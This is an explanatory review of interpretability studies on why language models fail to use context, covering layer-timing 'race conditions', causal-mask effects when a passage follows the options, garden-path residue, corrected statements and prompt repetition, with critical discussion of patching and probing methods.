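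In a third, causal test, Lepori and colleagues used attention knockout in blocks of five layers to stop all other tokens from reading either the cue or the distractors. Blocking the cue in early layers lowered accuracy, and blocking the distractors there raised it. From about the middle of the model onwards, neither made a difference. The results were similar in Llama-2-13B, and in Gemma-2-2B the effects ended around layer 10. These results rule out the possibility that the model keeps reading from the cue until the last layers, and they show that distractors lower accuracy through their effect on early layers.

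But the first claim is about reading the subject, while the knockouts blocked the cue and the distractors. By layer 20, the information from "fishing rod" may have moved to "bank", where the question's tokens could still be reading it at layer 25. Blocking the cue at layer 25 would then have no effect, even though the question's tokens were still reading the subject. A more direct test would stop the question's tokens from reading "bank" in one block of layers at a time. In a test of this type, the study of factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J found that the final token read the subject in the middle and upper layers.

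The window ends about 38% of the way through the layers of Gemma-2-2B and about 48% of the way through those of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers suggest that the window may lengthen as models get deeper, which would give deeper models more layers to resolve a word's meaning before information stops passing from that word to the question's tokens. Two models from one family are weak evidence for such a trend.

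### Evidence that the subject is unfinished

For the second claim, the researchers used Patchscopes to follow the sense of each ambiguous word through the layers. They took the word's state from every second layer, substituted it for the Xs at layer 3 of the prompt "Tell me about X X X", and let the model complete a sentence about what the word refers to. Another Google model, PaLM 2, judged whether each description matched the right sense and not the other one.

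In one example, the cue indicated that "spring" meant a source of water. The description from layer 0 was about the Spring Framework, a programming tool. The one from layer 6 was about the season, and the one from layer 8 was about water flowing out of the ground.

When the prompt contained distractors, the right sense tended to appear at later layers. It also appeared less often in question pairs that the model got wrong than in pairs it got right. Both results come from a cumulative score, which counts a word as resolved from the first layer that yields a correct description. A description that is correct by chance therefore counts at every later layer, and the score can't show whether the right sense disappears after it first appears.

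The three published examples all reach the right sense by layer 8, so a word would need a long delay to miss a window that closes near layer 20. Lepori and colleagues accordingly say that a delay leaves the question's tokens fewer layers within the window in which to read a finished state. They also note that in some failures the right sense never appeared. Those cases fit the wording of the second claim, since the subject was unfinished when the window closed, but not the idea of lateness, because the subject had no finished state at a higher layer for the question's tokens to miss.

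Evidence from other models is mixed on when a word's sense emerges. Scott and colleagues measured the distance between a word's two senses at different layers. In GPT-2 Small, the average distance was 0.07 in the first four layers and 0.22 in the middle ones, so most of the separation came later. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median was already 0.48 in the first seven layers and rose only to 0.55. Changing the order of the words in a sentence moved a word's state much less, by 0.11 and 0.22 in the same two groups of layers. However, the reordered sentences contained the same words, while the sentences for two senses mostly contained different ones. Some of the early distance in Llama may therefore reflect the different surrounding words rather than a settled sense.

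#### Cross-patching

Lepori and colleagues used activation patching to test whether an unfinished representation of the subject causes the wrong answer, which Patchscopes can't show. In cross-patching, they took the subject's state from the prompt without distractors, which the model nearly always answers correctly, and copied it into the same layer of the prompt with distractors. They tried every second layer in the lower half of the model, and accuracy rose in all three datasets.

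The design guards against simply transplanting an answer. The two questions in a pair differ only in words that come after the subject, so the causal mask prevents those words from affecting the subject's state. The same inserted state must then lead to "yes" for one question and "no" for the other, so a patch that only made "yes" more likely would fail.

Cross-patching therefore shows that some of the damage from distractors passes through the subject's state, which counts against the view that distractors confuse only the question's tokens. It provides little evidence about timing, because the donor's state may be better at every layer. Each distractor that attracts some attention leaves less for the cue. If "bank" acquires the river sense gradually across layers, less attention to the cue at each layer makes that sense weaker at any given layer and also delays it in reaching a given strength.

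#### Back-patching

Back-patching tests timing more directly because the donor is the failed run itself. The researchers took the subject's state after a layer $\ell$ in the upper half of the model and put it into a layer $\ell^*$ in the lower half:

$$h_s^{\ell^*} \leftarrow h_s^{\ell}, \qquad \ell^* < \ell$$

Here *s* is the position of the subject. Back-patching uses no information from an easier prompt. If the answer becomes correct, the failed run had already computed a state that could support the right answer, but at a layer where the question's tokens didn't use it. Back-patching raised accuracy in all three datasets. On word senses the gain was at least 30 points, which amounts to 36 or more of the 60 pairs that Gemma-2-9B had failed.

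The model might have benefited from extra computation instead of earlier access. After the patch, the subject's state passes through the layers between $\ell^*$ and $\ell$ a second time, which may finish a job that was incomplete the first time. Frozen back-patching removes this possibility by inserting the same state at every layer in between:

$$h_s^{k} \leftarrow h_s^{\ell} \quad \text{for every } k = \ell^*, \ell^*+1, \dots, \ell$$

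This is nearly the exact experiment needed to test the hypothesis. The tokens before the subject are unaffected, and the subject has the same state at layer $\ell$ as in the original run, so its states above that layer are also the same. The only change for the rest of the prompt is that later tokens can read the layer-$\ell$ state sooner.

The frozen version gave gains similar to those of ordinary back-patching. The main exception was at layers 2 and 4, where freezing the state worked less well, so extra processing helps somewhat there. The overall result also gives some of the missing evidence for the window, because the state at layer $\ell$ was available to later tokens in the original run too, from the next layer up, and the model still failed.

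### How much the search inflates success

In all these patching experiments, the researchers searched for a layer, or pair of layers, separately for each question pair. They counted a success if any choice produced both right answers. Such a search can succeed by chance. If each try has a probability *p* of producing a correct pair, and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* tries works is

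$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each try had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 10% for cross-patching, which allowed about 11 tries in Gemma-2-9B, and 70% for back-patching, which allowed about 120 combinations of layers. Patches at neighbouring layers tend to have similar effects, so the tries aren't independent and the real inflation of the success rate is smaller. But a pair that the model already answered correctly also gets about 120 chances to stay correct, so a patch that harms most questions can still show an improvement.

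The researchers therefore included a baseline in which they added random noise to the subject's state at each of the same lower layers, at two strengths and ten times each, for about 210 tries per question pair. They counted successes in the same lenient way. Accuracy rose only slightly, far less than with any of the patches, even though there were more tries with noise. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the model is so close to answering the failed questions correctly that any small disturbance would eventually correct them.

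The noise test doesn't rule out a stronger version of the claim, because the noise was weak. Its standard deviation was 1% or 5% of each number in the state, which moves the whole vector by about the same percentage of its length. Back-patching replaces the entire vector. After 5% noise, the state of "bank" still represents a bank in much the same way, but a state from twenty layers higher may be in a form that the lower layers can't use.

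Damaging the representation of the subject could itself improve the answers. In the gender dataset, for example, the cue is that the soldier is somebody's grandmother. If a patch makes the word "soldier" unrecognizable, the question becomes whether some unspecified person is a woman. The model can still answer this from the cue, and the stereotype about soldiers no longer interferes. The same is largely true when the cue is that someone holds a fishing rod and the question is whether an unidentified thing they see may be a geographical feature.

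One result from the appendix counts against this explanation. Inserting states from late layers into the earliest layers, where they should differ most from the usual states, regularly lowered accuracy, especially when the inserted states were frozen. A better control would insert an upper-layer state from an unrelated word, or from the same word in its other sense, and allow the same number of tries. If the hypothesis is right, a state from an unrelated word should seldom help, and one from the wrong sense should make the answers worse.

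The appendix also reports results from using one fixed pair of layers for all the word-sense questions. Many pairs gave modest gains, but none came near the gain of 30 points or more from the full search. The fixed-pair results are cleaner evidence, because each pair is tried only once per question and any question it spoils counts against it. Lepori and colleagues infer that different questions need different layers, which would make sense if the model resolves the meanings of some words in earlier layers than others. But chance successes in the full search would produce a similar pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, one could choose the layers on some words and test them on others. The dataset is small for this purpose, as its 120 pairs come from only 20 words.

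Some failures in Gemma-2-9B probably do come from late integration, since fixed layers gave modest gains and noise had a weak effect. The share of failures that back-patching repaired under the full search is an upper estimate of the share caused by late integration.

### From the test prompts to ordinary questions

The researchers acknowledge that the distractors are artificial. They built the prompts to put models under stress and don't claim that the prompts resemble real use. One distractor in a published example is just "Mr.", and another is a fragment of a bibliography. A model might treat such text as a sign that the prompt is damaged, or as a series of unrelated notes in which the fishing rod has nothing to do with the bank. Choosing settings near 50% accuracy made the interventions easier to measure, but the results therefore describe prompts selected for their difficulty.

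The experiments also lack the kind of error that motivated them. In the original example, no irrelevant text separates John's fishing trip from the bank, and without such distractors Gemma-2-9B answered nearly all the test questions correctly. Those questions ask directly for the sense of the word, while the ATM question also requires inferring that a riverside has no cash machines, which uses more layers. A race is therefore plausible in John's case, but the experiments didn't include questions that require this extra step.

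The word-sense dataset is also the only one in which the subject clearly comes between the cue and the question. In the gender prompts, "soldier" first appears in the cue, before "grandmother", so its representation there can't contain information from the rest of the cue at any layer. Lepori and colleagues must have patched the second occurrence, in the question, at least in the setting they chose for Gemma-2-9B. In that setting the cue came before the only distractor, so the first occurrence had the same state with or without the rest of the cue, and cross-patching it would have changed nothing.

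The race in that dataset is therefore short, between the second "soldier" and the few tokens after it. Those tokens can also get information directly from "grandmother" rather than through "soldier". The prompts about capital cities have the same structure, since "Egypt" comes before "Beirut" in the cue. An error on those prompts could also come from competition between what the prompt states and what the model learned in training, which depends more on the relative strength of the two than on timing.

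### State that moves deeper with each update

Mozer and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the original study, see the bank error as a small case of a general problem. Many tasks require a model to keep track of a situation that changes. If $s_t$ is the situation after event number *t*, and $x_t$ is the event, the update is

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A transformer that carries out these updates one at a time needs a higher layer for each, so every event moves the current state to a higher layer until no layers remain. Well before then, the lower layers at later tokens cannot use the current state.

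In one of their examples, a user asked Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to say whether it was higher or lower than each guess. The model answered "lower" to 60 and to 41, then "higher" to 70. No number fits all three replies. But depth can't have forced this mistake, because the earlier replies were still in the text and, as the researchers note, the model needed only to choose a reply consistent with them.

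Having too few layers is also a different problem from integrating context too late. The bank question needs two steps in a model with 42 layers, and Gemma-2-9B performs both correctly when there are no distractors. The architecture explains why a sense that appears at layer 25 can't help at layer 10, but why the sense appears so late, and why attention doesn't carry it to the question's tokens at layer 26, depends on what the model learned.

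Mozer and colleagues themselves list several ways in which transformers avoid the limit. A model can often look up an earlier fact instead of carrying it forward, as in the lookbacks that track characters' beliefs. It can update separate parts of a situation independently, such as the locations of two people. It can also combine events in groups. To check whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of ones, a model could combine neighbouring digits in the first layer, those pairs in the second, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 n$ layers for *n* digits. Training won't necessarily find such a solution, even when one is proven to exist.

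One test uses the shell game, in which a ball lies under one of several identical cups, the cups repeatedly change places, and the viewer has to say where the ball ended up. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, trained the video model Qwen3.5-4B on such games and used linear probes to find the ball's position in each layer after every swap. Only eight of the model's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The first layer from which a probe could read the position came about one attention layer later for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps probes could not read the position from any layer.

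This is close to what Mozer and colleagues predict. Combining swaps in groups would have taken about four rounds for ten swaps and seven for a hundred, so the trained model had learned a less efficient method than it could have. When the researchers changed the architecture so that attention layers could read their own earlier outputs, the position could be read from one fixed layer for all 100 swaps.

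Much larger models also seem to need written steps for this task. On videos with five cup swaps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was right 30% of the time when it answered directly, about the 33% expected from guessing, and 84% of the time when it could reason first. The model can evidently detect the swaps, so poor vision alone doesn't explain why its direct answers were no better than guessing. But Ye and colleagues probed only the small models they had trained, so the cause of GPT-6 Sol's errors is inferred from its answers.

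### Word senses in recent models

The bank error is much less common in newer models, although Mozer and colleagues give no error rates. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered correctly.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on choosing the right dictionary sense of a word in context. The best reached 95.6% on 4,861 items, and the leading models were all near 95%. In 2025, Meconi and colleagues reported 83.2% for GPT-4o on the previous version of the benchmark. The new version changed or removed 267 of 4,917 items, too few to account for a rise of 12 points. Many of the remaining errors concern distinctions so fine that lexicographers disagree about them.

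Determining the word's sense is easier in this task than in John's question, because the prompt marks the word, lists its possible senses and asks the model to pick one. Some of the models could also reason before answering. Philippov and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a ceiling on what the models could do without the list. A high score shows that a model can determine a word's sense when asked for it, but not that it can do so early enough to answer a question about something else, as it must in a race.

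Newer models may work out the sense of "bank" at a lower layer, keep using it at higher layers, or state it in their reasoning before they answer. Either of the first two changes would prevent context from being integrated too late within a single pass through the layers. The third would work around this problem without removing it, so the error could return when the model has to answer without reasoning first.

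## The view that some tokens are computed before the context arrives

Under the race conditions hypothesis, the model works out the right sense of "bank", but at a layer too high for the question's tokens to use. The failure is different if the prompt first says that John walks over to the bank and then says that he is going fishing. The causal mask then prevents "fishing" from affecting the representation of "bank" at any layer, so no higher layer has a better representation of it. At the final token, the model can attend to both words, but it has to combine "fishing" with a representation of "bank" computed without it.

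Back-patching therefore can't work here, since it helps only if some higher layer contains the riverside sense. Adding layers wouldn't put the cue into the state at "bank" either. Reordering the prompt or repeating "bank" after the cue might help.

### A passage before or after the options

Ok and Lee tested this view on multiple-choice questions about a passage. They used 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets: LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam), SciQ (science questions), and RACE-M and RACE-H (English exams for middle and high schools). The passage came either before the question and its four options (context-first) or after them (context-last). Average accuracy was 69.3% with the context first and 54.5% with it last, a gap of 14.7 points.

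Write *C* for the passage, *Q* for the question, *O* for the options and $h_O$ for the options' hidden states. In the context-last order, the mask makes these states a function of the question and options alone, so

$$h_O = f(Q, O) \quad \Rightarrow \quad I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

For a fixed question and set of options, the options' states contain no information about the passage if it comes after them, but can contain any amount if it comes first.

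Another possible cause of the gap is that models saw the context-last format less often in training. Instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, mostly uses context-first prompts, so it should widen the gap. Ok and Lee found a gap of 14.7 points in nine base models and 14.1 in their tuned versions. Five worked examples in the context-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results rule out instruction tuning as the main cause, but base models could have picked up the same preference from ordinary text, in which an exam passage usually comes before its questions. The examples also helped some models much more than others, raising Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 11 points.

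Models can still recall the options when a long passage follows them, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap. When Ok and Lee asked models to repeat each option word for word, the models succeeded 94.7% of the time with the context last and 93.5% with it first.

If the causal mask is responsible, models without one should do equally well whether the context comes first or last. The average gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5, whose encoder lets every token of the prompt read every other, and almost exactly zero in BERT and similar models. But the BERT-type models scored 21 to 24% on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing, so they would show little gap with or without a mask. The larger Flan-T5 models are a fair test, since the largest scored 77.4% and 76.0% in the two orders. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model whose tokens can read in both directions, is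 also a fair test. Its base version scored 77.6% with the context first and 78.0% with it last.

FalconMamba-7B has no attention, but it processes text from left to right, and its gap was over 18 points. The problem therefore seems to come from left-to-right processing in general. These models also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of left-to-right processing as well as changing the mask in a single model would.

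### Blocking and restoring access to the passage

Ok and Lee also intervened on the 21 models. In the context-first order, they used attention knockout to stop the options from attending to the passage. In the context-last order, they replaced the options' states in the middle and upper layers with states from the context-first run, or repeated the options after the passage.

| Prompt and intervention | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE-M | RACE-H | Average accuracy (%) |
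|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context first | 39 | 94 | 74 | 69 | 69.3 |
| Context first, options can't read it | 30 | 61 | 40 | 39 | 42.5 |
| Context last | 33 | 87 | 50 | 49 | 54.5 |
| Context last, options' states patched | 35 | 88 | 62 | 57 | 60.5 |
| Context last, options repeated | 36 | 92 | 64 | 60 | 62.8 |

The knockout lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, to 42.5%. If it had only recreated the context-last condition, accuracy should have fallen to about 54.5%. The eleven Qwen models explain the excess. Their accuracy dropped by 40 points on average, and several fell to the level of guessing. Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.5% on SciQ, compared with 93% when the context came last. The knockout must have damaged these models in some way beyond hiding the passage.

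The other ten models provide better evidence. The knockout lowered scores by an average of 12.6 points in the six Llama models and 11.5 in the four Gemma models, while moving the passage to the end lowered them by 13.1 and 14.4. In these two families, blocking the route from the passage to the options does about as much harm as moving the passage to the end.

Patching raised context-last accuracy by 6.0 points, again with large differences between families. The three Qwen3 models gained about 15 points each, but the Llama models lost about one point on average. All these models have the same mask, so the hypothesis doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the Llama models read the options at layers below the patched ones.

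The patch may also copy more than the passage's content. In the context-first run, the options' states can already include the model's judgment of which option is right, as Wong and colleagues found in their study of option letters, so patching would copy part of the answer. The result still supports the view that this judgment normally forms at the options and can't form there when the passage comes last, but it doesn't show that the recipient run made any new comparison between the passage and the options.

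Repeating the options avoids both problems because it does not directly edit the model's internal states. It helped all 21 models, by 8.2 points on average, and closed 56% of the gap.

Two further patterns support the mask explanation less than Ok and Lee suggest. They report that longer passages produce larger gaps. The gap is 6 to 7 points on LogiQA and SciQ, whose passages average about 70 tokens, and 21 to 25 points on the two RACE sets, whose passages average about 195 and 305. But models do poorly on LogiQA in any order, and they can answer most SciQ questions without the passage, so neither set leaves much room for a gap. Of the two RACE sets, the one with shorter passages has the larger gap. The gap was also about 20 points when the right answer was A, B or C, but only 9.9 when it was D. The mask hides the passage equally from all four options, whereas a tendency to choose D when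 uncertain would produce this difference.

### Why the final token doesn't make up the loss

The final token comes last in both orders, so it can attend to the passage, the question and the options. Ok and Lee argue that this isn't enough when the context comes last, because the final token alone must compare all four options with the passage, using option states that contain nothing about the passage. When the context comes first, each option's tokens can compare that option with the passage over many layers, and the final token only has to identify which option matched.

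In the context-last order, however, the passage's tokens come after the question and options, so the mask lets them attend to both. The token states of the sentence that answers the question could encode that it matches option B, and the final token could get the answer from them. The formula above doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only the options' states. Ok and Lee note that a good enough final step could in principle compensate for the options' lack of context.

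Models do use the passage when it comes last, at least in some tasks. Ok and Lee tested ten models on SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, and scored how much the model's words overlapped with the correct answer. The average score was 17.3 with no passage, 49.5 with the passage after the question and 61.2 with the passage before it. Putting the passage last therefore kept 73% of the gain from putting it first. On the multiple-choice sets, the 21 models did hardly better with the passage last than without it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, scored 66.4% without the passage, 75.5% with it last and 87.4% with it first, so putting it last kept 43% of the gain.

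When the passage comes after the options, the mask prevents a model from using it to judge each option at the option's own tokens. The loss in accuracy depends on how well the model has learned to use other routes, and a model that relies on this one will lose the most. Multiple-choice questions may encourage this reliance because they usually put the passage first. On this reading, the training data and the mask can both help explain the loss.

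When the options are repeated after the passage, the second copy can attend to the passage, the question and the first copy, yet accuracy is still 6.5 points below the context-first order. The remaining gap could arise because the question's tokens still lack the passage, because the model can still read the first copy of each option and any preference it formed there without evidence, or because the prompt format is unusual. Ok and Lee's experiments don't separate these causes, so the options' position most clearly accounts for only the part of the gap that repetition closes, which is a little over half.

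Step-by-step reasoning should also help, because the words the model writes come after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. Ok and Lee report that it narrowed the gap in the 21 models from 14.7 to 7.5 points. But accuracy fell in both orders, from 69.3% to 58.1% with the context first and from 54.5% to 50.6% with it last, so the gap shrank only because the better order lost more. The scoring also changed, from comparing the probabilities of four letters to extracting an answer from generated text. The paper's appendix gives a limit of 16 output tokens for all experiments, which would leave almost no room for reasoning if it applied here.

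The result for Gemini 3 Flash is much clearer because Ok and Lee scored its generated text in both conditions. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.9% when the context came last and from 87.4% to 92.9% when the context came first. The gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0.

### States that hold an abandoned reading

In the multiple-choice prompts, the early tokens lack information. Early tokens can also encode a reading that later words prove wrong. For example, in the garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first read "the deer" as what the man hunted. The word "ran" then shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause.

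In a transformer, the states of "the deer" in this sentence are identical to those in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man really is hunting the deer. The word "ran" comes later, so it can't change them. The states of "ran" and the words after it can hold the corrected analysis, so the model has both versions available when it processes later text. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters to see which version they use.

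Ding followed each garden-path sentence with the start of another sentence, such as "While the nurse washed", and compared two continuations that use the same words:

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

A higher *L* means the model is more likely to treat the baby as the object of "washed". If the abandoned reading of the deer still influences the model, it should raise *L*.

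The missing comma and the choice of verb could each raise *L* for other reasons. To remove their effects, Ding used four versions of the first sentence:

| | Verb that can take an object | Verb that can't |
|---|---|---|
| No comma | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods (GP) | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods (NB) |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods (CUE) | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods (NC) |

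For any measure *X*, the contrast is

$$A_X = (X_{\text{GP}} - X_{\text{NB}}) - (X_{\text{CUE}} - X_{\text{NC}})$$

Each bracket compares the two verbs under the same punctuation. An effect of the verb alone appears in both brackets and cancels between them, while an effect of the comma alone cancels within each bracket. What remains is the part that appears only when the comma is absent and the verb also allows an object. Only then does a model build the wrong reading and later have to abandon it.

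For *L*, the contrast was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72 nats, enough to double the odds that the baby becomes an object. Ding calls this effect the residue. When the deer was the object, as in the sentence with "it", the same calculation gave a larger effect, and the residue was 76% of that.

A model might instead have learned that this writer leaves out commas after verbs like "hunted". Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lacks the comma but can't be misread that way, because "they" can't be an object. If the habit explained the whole residue, this sentence would have raised *L* as much as the garden path did. The garden path raised it by 0.47 nats more, so about two thirds of the residue depends on a noun that could be an object. The residue also appeared in text the models generated, where the share of continuations with an object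 rose by an average of 5 percentage points across 12 models.

#### Which tokens carry the residue

Ding then used activation patching on nine models. At every layer, he replaced the states of "the deer" with states from the version with a comma, in which the deer is already the subject. In Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only 1% of the residue remained, though statistical error allows for up to about 22%. More remained in smaller models, up to 71% in Qwen3-8B-Base, and the pooled estimate was 37%.

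The new states of "the deer" had their effect through the grammatical role they contain, not through information about the comma. States from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma, also removed most of the residue. When Ding instead used states from the same sentence in a different context, where the deer was still an object, 70 to 111% of the residue remained.

Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left the residue unchanged on average but nearly doubled it in the two largest models. Those states apparently hold the corrected analysis and counteract the old one. The higher a model's surprisal at "ran", the less strongly it predicted an object in a later garden-path sentence. The effect depended mainly on the same states, which supports that interpretation. So the models store the correction, but at different tokens from the old analysis, and both sets of tokens affect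 how they process later text.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states of "the deer" only in the upper half of the model had no effect, so later tokens must take information from these states in the lower and middle layers. Similarly, when a model is asked about a fact, the later tokens of the question take information from the fact's subject within a limited range of layers.

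These experiments give the most direct evidence that later tokens keep using states formed before the decisive words arrived, but they give less evidence about wrong answers. Reusing a recent sentence structure isn't a mistake, and people do it after garden-path sentences too. When Ding asked the models "Did the man hunt the deer?", they often answered yes, as people do. But across sentences, the tendency to answer yes was not positively related to the size of the residue. A false belief about the deer may therefore affect the answer through some other mechanism.

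### Corrected statements

A correction in plain words poses a similar problem. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". He compared the log-odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" with those in a control text where Thursday was the day of a dinner. In eight models, the log-odds were 0.6 to 2.3 nats higher after the overridden statement than in the control, though the models could still have favoured "Monday". In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they were lower than in the control.

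Attention knockout showed that the old value usually reaches the answer by a different route from the garden-path residue. In five of the eight models with a pull, blocking attention from the answer to the first statement didn't reduce the pull at all, but blocking attention from the later positions to that statement removed most or all of it. In these models, information about "Thursday" reaches the answer through the words of the correction. Those words come after both the first statement and the word "Correction", so they can attend to both. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer attended directly to the first statement, as later text does to "the deer".

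Ding also replaced the old statement's states with states from a text in which the word "Mistake" came before the statement. This warning should have reduced the statement's pull if the pull arose because the model processed the statement before the correction. Contrary to Ding's prediction, between 72 and 108% of the pull remained in the eight models. The continued influence of corrected statements is therefore weak support for the view that early states are the problem, even where the answer draws on them directly.

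### Repeating the prompt

If a token is poorly represented because it precedes the context, repeating the prompt should help, since every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) illustrates this by dividing the grid of attention weights into blocks, one for each pair of copies. The causal mask removes half of each block in which a copy attends to itself, but the blocks in which a later copy attends to an earlier one are complete. The states in the first copy still lack later context, so the second copy attends to incomplete representations. The paper adds that models need fine-tuning to make full use of the extra access.

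*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) popularized the idea of repeating the question, adding "Read the question again:" and a second copy after the original. On arithmetic problems, this raised text-davinci-003's accuracy by an average of 3.8 points when it answered directly and 2.2 points when it reasoned step by step. ChatGPT improved in 71% of comparisons, but it got worse on some datasets where it already wrote out its reasoning without being asked. On one set of algebra problems, its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 59.5%. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined.

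The gains didn't carry over well to other models and tests. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested re-reading on six models with 750 hand-checked questions. Re-reading significantly helped the two Llama 3 models, but the largest gain in any other model was 2%. GPT-3.5, for which the original study had reported gains, didn't clearly benefit. The published version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), added two older model families and again found few significant differences for re-reading or any other technique. These tests let the models reason before answering, which may have left little for a second reading to add.

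The effect of repetition also depends on which part of the prompt is repeated. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) repeated only the question, three or five times, in reading tests on five models and found no significant gain. Their standard prompt already put the passage before the question, so the question's tokens could attend to the passage the first time. Under the mask account, repeating the question should therefore help little. Putting the question both before and after the passage, which lets the passage's tokens attend to the question, didn't help either. For these tasks, the passage's states seem to be good enough even when computed without access to the question.

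In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt. They tested seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, in February and March 2025 and told them not to reason. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly lowered it. At their lenient threshold for significance, chance alone would have produced about three or four significant improvements and as many significant declines. On a test that gives a list of 50 names and then asks for the 25th, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

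Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length produced no gain, so length doesn't explain the benefit of repetition. This control doesn't separate better access to context from the benefit of processing the same words twice. The effect of prompt order is more informative. Repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it, as the mask account predicts, since options that precede the question have more to gain from a second copy.

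#### Models that reason in text

When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repeating the request gave almost no benefit, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They suggest that reasoning often begins by repeating the request, so the model supplies the second copy itself. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three open reasoning models began by restating the question in 71 to 86% of their solutions to school mathematics problems.

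To test whether looking back at the question helps, Hao and colleagues took failed solutions, cut each one off halfway and let the model continue. In half of the runs, they first inserted the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". This raised accuracy on those problems from 15.9% to 26.2% in a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 and from 21.3% to 29.3% in Qwen3-8B. The phrase had no effect on Qwen3-8B's base version, which hadn't been trained further in reasoning. The phrase contains none of the question's content, so the gain depends on what the model does next. The experiment didn't include a neutral phrase such as "let me check my work", which might have produced some of the same gain by interrupting a bad line of thought.

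Copying more of the prompt doesn't always help. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted arithmetic problems spread over prompts of 64,000 tokens. Its wrong solutions copied much more of the prompt than its correct ones, even among problems that needed the same number of steps. The copying may not have caused the errors, since the model may copy more when it is already having trouble. But the copied text comes after the whole prompt, so the causal mask lets its tokens attend to all of it, and in the wrong solutions the model still failed to find or use what it needed.

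## The view that context is encoded but not used in the decision

When context arrives too late, or after the token that needs it, the final token lacks a fact it should have. The model could also fail to use a fact that the final token does encode. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calls this "know but don't tell". The researchers probed models on long prompts and found that the hidden states encoded the position of the needed information, but the models often failed to use it in their answers.

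Li, Krishnan and Padman make the fullest case for this view on questions like the car wash one. In August 2026 they concluded that missing a hidden constraint is "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem". On their account, the final token's state encodes that the car has to be at the car wash, but the later layers don't use this to choose between walking and driving. If this is right, prompting a model to think harder about requirements won't help much, because it already encodes them. A remedy would have to change what the later layers do with them.

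### Four conditions for a routing failure

The researchers used 100 scenarios, each in the same four kinds of version as in CORE-100. In the Active version, the constraint applies but the prompt doesn't state it. In the Explicit version, the prompt states it, and in the Removed version, it no longer applies. The fourth version is a salience control. The researchers then tested four conditions on two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B (40 layers) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (24 layers). The log-odds gap in the table is between the right answer and the tempting one.

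| Condition | Measurement | Requirement | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accuracy of a linear probe at telling Active from Removed prompts | At least 80% | 94.5% (layer 27) | 88.0% (layer 20) |
| Symmetry | Difference in the probe's accuracy between the two kinds of prompt | At most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | Rank correlation between the probe's score and the log-odds gap | At least 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
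| Repair | Change in the gap after patching an Active prompt | Large | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| | Change in the gap after patching a Removed prompt | Small | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

In the repair test, the researchers copied the final token's state from the Explicit version of a scenario into the Active or Removed version, at the layer where the probe had worked best. Both models had passed the knowledge and symmetry tests and fallen short on routing, but the patch shifted only Qwen's answers. The researchers conclude that Qwen uses the constraint only weakly, while in GPT-OSS it is "decodable yet unread by the decision head".

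### What the probe may be reading

Active and Removed prompts differ in their wording as well as in the constraint. How much they differ depends on where the 100 scenarios came from. Li, Krishnan and Padman call their set CORE100, but it is probably not CORE-100, the set of carefully checked pairs in the revision of *The Model Says Walk*, which the three wrote with two other researchers.

Judging by the scores, the scenarios probably came from the older HOB benchmark instead. All fourteen models score within 3.5 points of their HOB results on both Active and Removed prompts, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 89% of Active prompts and 60% of Removed prompts right in the August paper, 89% and 63% on HOB, and 100% and 82% on the checked pairs. The source matters because hardly any of HOB's pairs are minimal, and the two prompts in a pair differ in length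 by ten words on average.

The researchers put all versions of a scenario in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed just by memorizing that "gift card" means no constraint. It could still learn wording patterns that many of the rewrites share.

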